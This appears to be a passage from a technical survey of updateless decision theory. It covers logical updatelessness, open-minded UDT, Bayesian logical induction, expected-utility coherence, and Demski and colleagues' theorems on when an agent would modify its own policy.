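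Nesov had objected that this predictor might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, since its prediction does not depend on the agent's decision. On this view, the agent's poor result is unsurprising. Dai answered that the predictor, unlike a rock, reaches its conclusion by reasoning about the agent's decision theory. Both agree that the agent's choice has no effect once the agent has treated the prediction as settled, but they disagree about whether it should have done so.

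Another commenter suggested that the agent could decide not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev replied that the formal versions of UDT at the time included no concept of when to stop thinking. An agent that searches for proofs does not know that it will use only a small part of its computing power, so it cannot prove that one-boxing would lead to a favourable prediction.

The same weakness appears in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money. Each receives the sum they wrote unless the total is over $10, in which case neither gets anything. Two superintelligent players could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will predict the demand and settle for $1. In both problems, the stronger player would do better if the weaker one could count on it to ignore what it had worked out.

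### Choosing a policy early

An agent can achieve this by choosing a policy before doing most of its thinking. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to select a policy. The policy specifies how to use what the agent learns from running the inductor longer. The agent might select "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" against the weaker predictor, and "pay, even if I later calculate that the digit is even" in the digit mugging.

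The agent has to choose the policy after it has thought long enough to have sensible beliefs about predictors and digits, but before it has worked out this particular prediction or digit. There may be no such point if the predictor is so weak that the agent can work out its prediction almost immediately. By the post's own account, the method does not promise the kind of insight that a real solution would give.

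*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* assumes we already have a good theory of logical counterfactuals, and asks whether we could then make an agent updateless about logic. The agent would use the theory to work out how well it would have done with a different strategy, and trust the answer at least as much as its own intuition. The post calls the result a somewhat plausible substitute for updatelessness, but this approach depends on first solving the problem of untaken actions.

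### Open-minded updatelessness

Another proposal, open-minded UDT, lets the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked, or when further reflection changes its view of how to choose a prior. The agent still doesn't update its prior on ordinary observations.

Supporters worry that an ordinary updateless agent with a broad prior would never learn. Suppose its prior gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a world ruled by lizards, who pay $1,000,000 to any agent that would refuse counterfactual muggings in worlds without lizards. Under this prior, the agent expects to gain $1,000 from the lizards by refusing, but only about $45 by paying in an ordinary mugging. It therefore refuses every such mugging, even after it is certain that there are no lizards. An agent that updates would stop caring about the lizards at that point.

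One reply is that any Bayesian agent can have a bad prior. Someone might never eat an apple because they think it fairly likely that a god will punish apple-eaters after death, and no experience in this life would correct them. On this view, the remedy is to start with a reasonable prior that gives such gods and lizards very little weight. Supporters of the objection answer that the problem is worse for UDT, because a UDT agent can go on obeying the lizards after ruling them out.

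A more fundamental criticism is that the agent cannot know in advance which revisions are safe. Omega could just as easily punish agents for revising their priors after reflection as for updating on the result of a coin flip. An agent can therefore correct mistakes in its original prior only by giving up some of the benefits of being updateless.

Supporters suggest a compromise for repeated muggings, in which the agent pays only a limited number of times or only some fraction of the time. The critics accept that this may be a sensible way to spread the risk, but point out that each decision still involves the same trade-off. They doubt that any general theory can remove it, and would rather study which priors and environments we actually face.

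### Bayesian logical induction

Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat its thoughts the way an updateless agent treats its observations. In their mugging with a biased coin, Omega's procedure determined how far the agent should act on the demonstration flips. They hope an agent could treat calculations the same way, acting as if it had updated on them whenever that was advantageous, which would limit the damage from poor early beliefs.

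To do this, the agent needs something that can serve as an observation when it thinks. Demski and colleagues propose using the entire list of probabilities it assigns. A policy then assigns an action to every possible list, including lists on which the digit is almost certainly even.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences each day. A sentence that records all of tomorrow's probabilities is far longer than any sentence that has a probability today. Demski and colleagues call the sentences that have probabilities "small" and the rest "large". Logical induction places no useful restrictions on an agent's beliefs about large sentences.

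Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction adds some. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices obey the finite laws of probability every day, as far as propositional logic goes. This restores averaging among sentences with positive prices. Eisenstat leaves the prices of small sentences alone, apart from some rounding, and chooses the prices of large ones to meet two main conditions:

- Conditional on a later day's prices, the agent adopts those prices as its own. If it conditions on the prices for two later days, it adopts those of the later day.
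- Today's probability of any sentence is the average of its possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possible list of prices is.

In symbols, with L standing for a possible list of tomorrow's prices,

P(φ) = Σ P(tomorrow's prices are L) × L(φ)

Suppose the agent's probability that the digit is even is 0.6 today, and the agent knows that it will be either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow. The second condition requires the agent to give probability 5/8 to the list containing 0.9 and 3/8 to the list containing 0.1, since 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1 = 0.6. For every other sentence, the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities under the same weights must also equal today's probability. Tomorrow, the agent reaches its new beliefs by conditioning on the list it finds, as though it had made an observation.

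But the conditions also allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average of tomorrow's possible prices then equals today's price for every sentence, but the agent has given probability zero to any change in its beliefs. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, particularly because the agent's beliefs about small sentences will usually imply that some prices are going to change. They take this as a sign that large sentences need further conditions. They also sketch a version that avoids rounding by replacing the sum with an integral.

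UDT has to condition on its responses to these lists as well as on the lists themselves. Demski and Martín Soto earlier found rationality conditions sufficient to define a version of UDT for uncertainty about computations. Demski and colleagues say this version was not very good, and suggest two conditions for extending the agent's beliefs from small sentences to large ones.

The first condition, which Soto proposed, is universal instantiation. The agent should believe every instance of a general statement, however long, at least as strongly as it believes the statement itself. For example, if the agent believes the short sentence "for any list of prices, Omega correctly predicts whether I would pay after reaching it", it should believe this about a particular list with a million entries. The second condition is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus the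 expected value of B.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to work for an agent that is uncertain about its own computations. They do not yet know how to ensure that such an agent would ignore its early beliefs when it has better information.

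## Coherence between the choices of one agent

The axioms of expected utility describe how an agent's preferences fit together, so a single choice can't violate them. It takes three comparisons to show a violation of transitivity and two to show a violation of independence. UDT 1.1 makes only one choice, of a whole policy, and then carries it out, so it is unclear why the axioms should apply to it. UDT 1.0 makes a separate choice for each observation, and these choices can conflict, as they did in the example of the red and green buttons. It is unclear whether such an agent, when making one choice, would want to let itself make the others.

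### An agent with one decision to make

Vladimir Nesov thinks that updatelessness removes the foundation of expected utility. On his account, preferences take the form of an expectation because an agent's decisions have to cohere with one another. An agent that chooses one policy makes only one decision, which has no others to cohere with, so its preferences don't have to take this form. Considering the policy's actions separately doesn't help, because they can seem incoherent by themselves. For example, handing Omega $10 after seeing heads is a loss for an agent that wants money, and it makes sense only as part of the policy.

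We can also infer very little about how an agent decides from a single choice. In the mugging, paying leads to −$10 or $100, and refusing leads to $0 either way. An agent that pays may be maximising expected money, or it may be choosing the policy whose best outcome is highest.

One reply is that a preference ranking has to cover many possible problems, even if the agent will face only one of them. A designer writes the ranking before knowing what Omega will ask for, or whether Omega will turn up. If the designer ranks policies by their worst outcome, the agent refuses to pay. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a thief takes $50 from the agent and Omega never appears, both policies have the same worst outcome, −$50, and the agent becomes indifferent between them. Independence rules out this kind of change, in which a risk unrelated to Omega alters the agent's preference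 between the policies.

Nesov could answer that the thief and the mugging together form one larger problem, for which the agent again chooses one policy. Being indifferent in the larger problem is odd, but it doesn't contradict any of the agent's other choices. So the reply to Nesov gives a designer a reason to want preferences in the expected utility form, but it doesn't prove that an updateless agent must have them. UDT's formula contains an expectation from the start, so Nesov's argument leaves the formula usable but removes one of its usual justifications.

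He also sees a possible case against updatelessness here. Some coherence between separate actions seems desirable in its own right, and an agent that updates has more of it.

### Two copies and three buttons

In *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) had raised a different doubt about the expected utility form. He found the independence axiom reasonable for mixtures that reflect uncertainty about which world is actual, because only one world is actual and what happens in the others need not affect what we want in this one. He found it much less reasonable for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is within a world.

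In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works, and that each is equally likely to be the one:

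| Original gets | Copy gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1/2 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 1/2 |

You should press C. But if we treat "I get vaccine A" as a consequence and average over the probability of being the original, our preferences violate Independence. Independence requires that the better vaccine for the original not depend on what the copy gets, but it is better for the original to get B when the copy gets A, and A when the copy gets B. We could instead use consequences that cover both rooms, such as "we both get vaccine A". These are the same whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

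A commenter rewrote the problem as a game between two strangers in numbered rooms and asked what was interesting about it. Each stranger wins $100 if they press buttons for different numbers. Dai replied that game theory already allows for interactions between players, and that the game-theoretic solution doesn't use the probability of being in a particular room. Another commenter thought Dai had represented the states wrongly, because being somewhere else is a different state of the world. Dai answered that one world can contain both copies, and you may be either.

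A third commenter explained the problem by counting. Two players with three options each have nine joint choices, and a utility function can assign any value to each of the nine. If we instead value each player's options separately and add the results, we have only six numbers. The vaccine example shows that this may not be enough. The chances in the two rows with different vaccines add up to 2, and those in the two rows with matching vaccines add up to 1. If every chance were the sum of a number for the original's vaccine and a number for the copy's, these totals would be equal, because each pair of rows would use all four numbers once.

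This example doesn't violate the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms. An updateless agent ranks propositions such as "my program outputs 'press C'", which has a value of 1, while the corresponding propositions for A and B have a value of 1/2 each. Averaging and impartiality don't require the agent to value what happens in one room by itself. As with the absent-minded driver, the axiom that fails concerns mixtures, and it fails because one policy operates in two places.

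Nesov argued in the same discussion that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two agents will exist. Each can produce one unit of what it wants or two units of what the other wants. On average, each goal gets half a unit if both agents would serve themselves and one unit if they would serve each other. The best choice in one world then depends on what the agent in the other world would have done, and Nesov concluded that independence is only an approximation.

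This shows that we can't always value one world's action without considering the other world, but it doesn't show that independence fails for complete outcomes. An agent can still assign a utility to each world's complete outcome and average over the worlds, as it does in the mugging, where Savage's sure-thing principle holds. Dai suggested in the discussion that an agent can assign probabilities to its observations as long as what it wants in one branch doesn't depend on what it wants in another. This condition amounts to separability across observations.

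### Choosing not to change

An agent using UDT 1.0 makes many choices that need to fit together. One test of whether they do is whether the agent would want to rewrite itself if it could. *Seeking Collaborators*, in which Demski describes a research project on this question, treats the test as a consistency requirement that most existing decision theories fail.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a failure of CDT. A researcher with access to an AI system's original source code can release a virus that will cost the system and the researcher $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, and so does an agent that follows any procedure CDT would replace itself with. The researcher reasons about the original code, and later rewriting can't affect the researcher's conclusions. EDT has a similar problem.

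Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. In their model, some of the agent's actions are self-modifying. Such an action m forces particular responses to other observations. Each has a look-alike, m̂, which appears the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. The effective policy eff(π) is what a policy π amounts to in practice. To find it, we replace each self-modifying action with its look-alike and write in the responses that the action would have forced.

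Their first assumption is policy fairness, which says that only effective behaviour matters:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂)

A fair environment may punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but not for using C++ instead of Python. No theorem would be possible without some such assumption, because the environment could punish agents for staying the same. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes a comparable assumption, that the agent's utilities and its beliefs about what it will observe don't depend on self-modifications. It points out that a designer then needn't penalise all self-modification, which would also discourage harmless changes such as making the code faster.

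Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the effective version of any such policy has the same value and involves no self-modification. The theorem allows ties, so an agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and acting as if it had may still modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 makes all of an agent's choices in one computation, so the agent never has to trust the choices it makes elsewhere. They want results consistent with what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a later self, or a successor, without predicting exactly what it will do.

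### Trust in UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 considers one response at a time while it is uncertain about the others, so it suits the Vingean principle better. But an agent that foresees coordination problems has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. The second assumption, policy coordination, rules these problems out. For every policy π,

if E(u | π* = π) ≥ E(u | π* = the agent's actual policy), then for every observation o, E(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = the agent's actual response to o)

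In words, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button example violates this, because pressing green twice is the better policy but red looks better when the agent considers either press alone.

If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one after some observation, so that its actual policy included that action. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By coordination, the effective policy's response to that observation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But this response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

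Demski and colleagues criticise their own proof for assuming too much. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that the agent's decisions look good to it, not because of anything it knows about how it makes decisions.

Their third theorem replaces the two assumptions with five others. Suppose the agent has observed o and is thinking about how it responds to another observation, o′. Let N be the set of actions it can take after o without modifying itself. We need names for two descriptions of an action at o′:

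b = the a′ that maximises E(u | π*(o′) = a′)

j = the a′ that maximises the highest value, over all a in N, of E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = a′)

So b is the response to o′ that looks best by itself, and j is the o′ half of the best pair of actions. The agent can use these descriptions without knowing which actions they pick out, just as a diner can decide to order the cheapest dish before seeing the prices. The assumptions are:

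- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes exactly one response. If m is available after o, it forces a single response r to a single other observation o′, so mod(m) = {(o′, r)} with o′ ≠ o, and r is not itself self-modifying.
- Fine-grained fairness: forcing a response is exactly as good as performing the look-alike when the policy already contains that response. E(u | π*(o) = m) = E(u | π*(o) = m̂ and π*(o′) = r).
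- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "I do whatever is best" as from the best specific pair of actions. The maximum over a in N of E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = j) is at least the maximum over a in N and all a′ of E(u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = a′). The same must hold if any other set of actions replaces N, both here and in the definition of j.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair. P(b = j) = 1.
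- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 will choose. P(π*(o′) = b) = 1, and similarly for every other observation.

The proof compares an arbitrary self-modifying action m with the best action in N:

1. By limited self-modification, m forces only one response, r. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth exactly as much as m̂ together with r.
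2. The look-alike m̂ is in N, so this is no more than the value of r combined with the best action in N.
3. The response r is one of those available after o′, so this is no more than the value of the best pair.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action in N combined with "my response to o′ is j".
5. By action coordination, the agent is certain that j and b are the same, so we can replace j with b.
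6. By knowledge of decision procedure, the agent is already certain that its response to o′ is b. Conditioning on this adds nothing, which leaves the value of the best action in N by itself.

So m is never better than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

Demski and colleagues also give an earlier variant, which assumes that learning any one of the agent's responses never changes which of its other responses is best. This assumption fails for the buttons under any prior, because red is better if the other press is red and green is better if the other press is green. In exchange, the variant has a stronger conclusion, that no self-modifying action is better than its look-alike.

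### How much the agent has to know

Suppose that at the first button press the agent has the extra option of pressing green and rewiring itself to press green the second time. By fine-grained fairness, this option is worth $10. Under the earlier prior, which gives each press an 80% chance of being red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green without rewiring is worth $2, so the agent rewires itself. The theorem doesn't apply because action coordination fails, since red looks best for the second press considered alone but the best pair of presses has green second.

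Now suppose the agent is 99% sure it will press green each time, and the presses are still independent. Green looks best both by itself and as part of the best pair. But pressing green without rewiring is worth 0.99 × $10 = $9.90. The agent therefore still prefers to rewire itself to gain an extra ten cents, and this time faith in joint argmax fails.

By the Jeffrey-Bolker averaging axiom, if the agent leaves its second response open, the value of its first action is an average over the responses it might give. This average can equal the value of the best pair only if the agent gives no probability to any worse response. So the assumptions together require an agent with coherent probabilities to be certain that, after its best first action, it will respond as well as possible. It may still be unsure which of several best responses it will give. Because worse responses have probability zero,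 we also need another way to define their conditional expected utilities, as we did for actions that an agent can tell it won't take.

Demski and colleagues call their result Vingean because the agent needn't know which action it will take, but they recognise part of this difficulty. They compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say this almost violates the Vingean principle. The averaging argument suggests that, for coherent agents, "almost" understates the conflict.

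They also criticize the model's severe limits on self-modification. They expect to relax these limits, but some may have to remain. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it will never have observed all the consequences. The model assumes that self-modifications always work, and it doesn't allow an action that inspects the current policy to determine what to change. Finally, the assumptions place one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a framework in which an agent can do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry out the calculations.

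None of the assumptions follows from the axioms of conditional expected utility. Any coherent prior and suitable utility function satisfy those axioms, but some of these pairs violate each assumption about the agent's beliefs or values. A world that fines rewired robots a dollar violates both fairness conditions, and the button prior violates both coordination conditions. An agent that assigns a 1% probability to a fault in its program violates knowledge of decision procedure, and the confident button-presser violates faith in joint argmax. Limited self-modification concerns which actions exist, so no ranking could guarantee it.

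### Correlations that an earlier choice doesn't share

Before publishing these theorems, Demski had only conjectured that an agent following UDT would choose to keep following it. A critic replied in the comments that this was probably false for updateless EDT, with an argument that bears on the fairness assumptions. The critic argued that the agent's decisions today and tomorrow may be correlated with different things under its prior, so the agent may not want its decision tomorrow to rely on correlations that today's decision doesn't share.

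Suppose that on Tuesday the agent will play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with a million dollars for mutual cooperation, against a program whose choice is strongly correlated with its own. It expects to cooperate. On Monday it can bind itself to defect, and under its prior, whether it binds itself is no evidence about what the other program will choose. If the other program cooperates with probability q, binding itself is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, and leaving itself free is worth 1,000,000q. So on Monday the agent binds itself to defect, for an extra $1,000, even though on Tuesday it would choose to cooperate.

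This case violates fine-grained fairness. The other program probably defects too if we condition on the policy itself being to defect on Tuesday, but it is as likely to cooperate as before if we condition on Monday's act of forcing a defection.

Demski replied that theorems of this kind always depend on assumptions, so one should ask which assumption excludes the counterexample and how bad it is to need it. He thought that deciding now and binding oneself earlier differ in how the agent reaches its policy, and fairness already requires the environment to ignore such differences. The critic agreed that the assumption would be enough but doubted that it is usually true. A person who programs an AI to take some action probably makes a choice that correlates with other people's choices, whereas a superintelligence that decides whether to take the same action a thousand years later, with a vastly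 larger computer, probably correlates with other superintelligences.

The critic seems right that this is a large assumption. Updateless EDT acts on whatever correlations its prior contains, and nothing in the theory makes an action and an earlier commitment to it equally good evidence about everything else. Demski suggested a more modest standard for cases where fairness fails, under which UDT still succeeds if it chooses a different successor that is reasonable for the situation.

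*Understanding Trust* had put self-modifying actions in a separate class, with known effects that were certain to work. Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* also changes this part of the model. It treats every action as having some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, so there is no longer a sharp distinction between self-modification and other actions. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski, posting as abramdemski (2025), recalls that the "communication" in the title came from Scott Garrabrant, who heard a talk on the earlier theorems and became excited about improving them by letting instances of UDT communicate with one another.

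Demski has since made this line of work a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, he now concentrates on trust between agents that do update. He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

### Evidential decision theory for policies, or a rival to it

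UDT 1.1 applies EDT's criterion to policies instead of acts, and some philosophers conclude that the two theories don't conflict. EDT identifies the best act for someone who has seen heads, while UDT identifies the best policy for someone who might see heads or tails. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in William MacAskill's work. On this view, an agent that would rewrite itself before meeting Omega needn't be inconsistent, because it would be evaluating policies at one time and acts at another.

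Demski offers two arguments that the theories are rivals. In the first, he treats a decision problem as a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a history and a utility. We can then run EDT and UDT in the same problem and compare how well they do on average, so they are competing answers to one question. The comparison is fair only if the problem is calibrated for both procedures. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the procedure that pays does better on average.

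A defender of the compatible view can reply that judging a procedure by its average results already favours policies. Demski also admits that UDT has a disadvantage here. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs and desires, but UDT also needs a prior, which the problem doesn't specify. So UDT describes an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is optimal for all of them.

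His second argument concerns what makes a collection of decisions belong to one agent. In nature, he says, we recognise an agent by how its parts serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and an animal's parts mostly don't work against each other. Good advice to such an agent shouldn't set its decisions against each other either.

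Demski's first suggestion for making this precise uses Pareto-optimality. We treat the agent as having separate preferences in each situation. Its decisions conflict if some other way of deciding would be better in at least one situation and worse in none, judged by its preferences in each situation. Pressing red twice fails this test, because pressing green twice is better at both presses. EDT fails it in a symmetrical version of the mugging. Suppose that whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $10, and also pays $100 if the agent would have handed over $10 had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases gains $90 however the coin lands. An agent that updates on the coin sees only a loss of $10 from paying, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing.

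In the ordinary mugging, by contrast, paying is worse for the agent that sees heads and better for the agent that sees tails, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other. The argument against conflict therefore doesn't show that everyone should pay Omega. Someone might also deny that the two versions of the agent share a purpose. Nesov allows that something other than a single updateless decision might make an agent's actions coherent.

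Demski can include both possibilities by using Geometric UDT, which LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists among the work on letting updateless agents learn. Geometric UDT divides the possible worlds into groups that represent the agent's moral uncertainty (uncertainty about what it should care about) and requires the agent's policy to be Pareto-optimal across the groups. If a single group contains every world, this is ordinary UDT, and the agent pays in the original mugging. If the heads worlds and the tails worlds form separate groups, paying is worth −$10 in one group and $100 in the other, so Pareto-optimality permits both paying and refusing.

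Demski uses this to allow for an agent that refuses because it wants money in the real world and treats the coin's result as part of what determines which world it should care about. He expects the finest divisions to lead to fully updateful behaviour, though this requires some rule beyond Pareto-optimality. The agent can still rank policies by conditional expected utility within each group, but Pareto-optimality across groups leaves some policies unranked, so it doesn't guarantee the complete ordering that Bolker's first axiom requires. Demski has not worked out the details.
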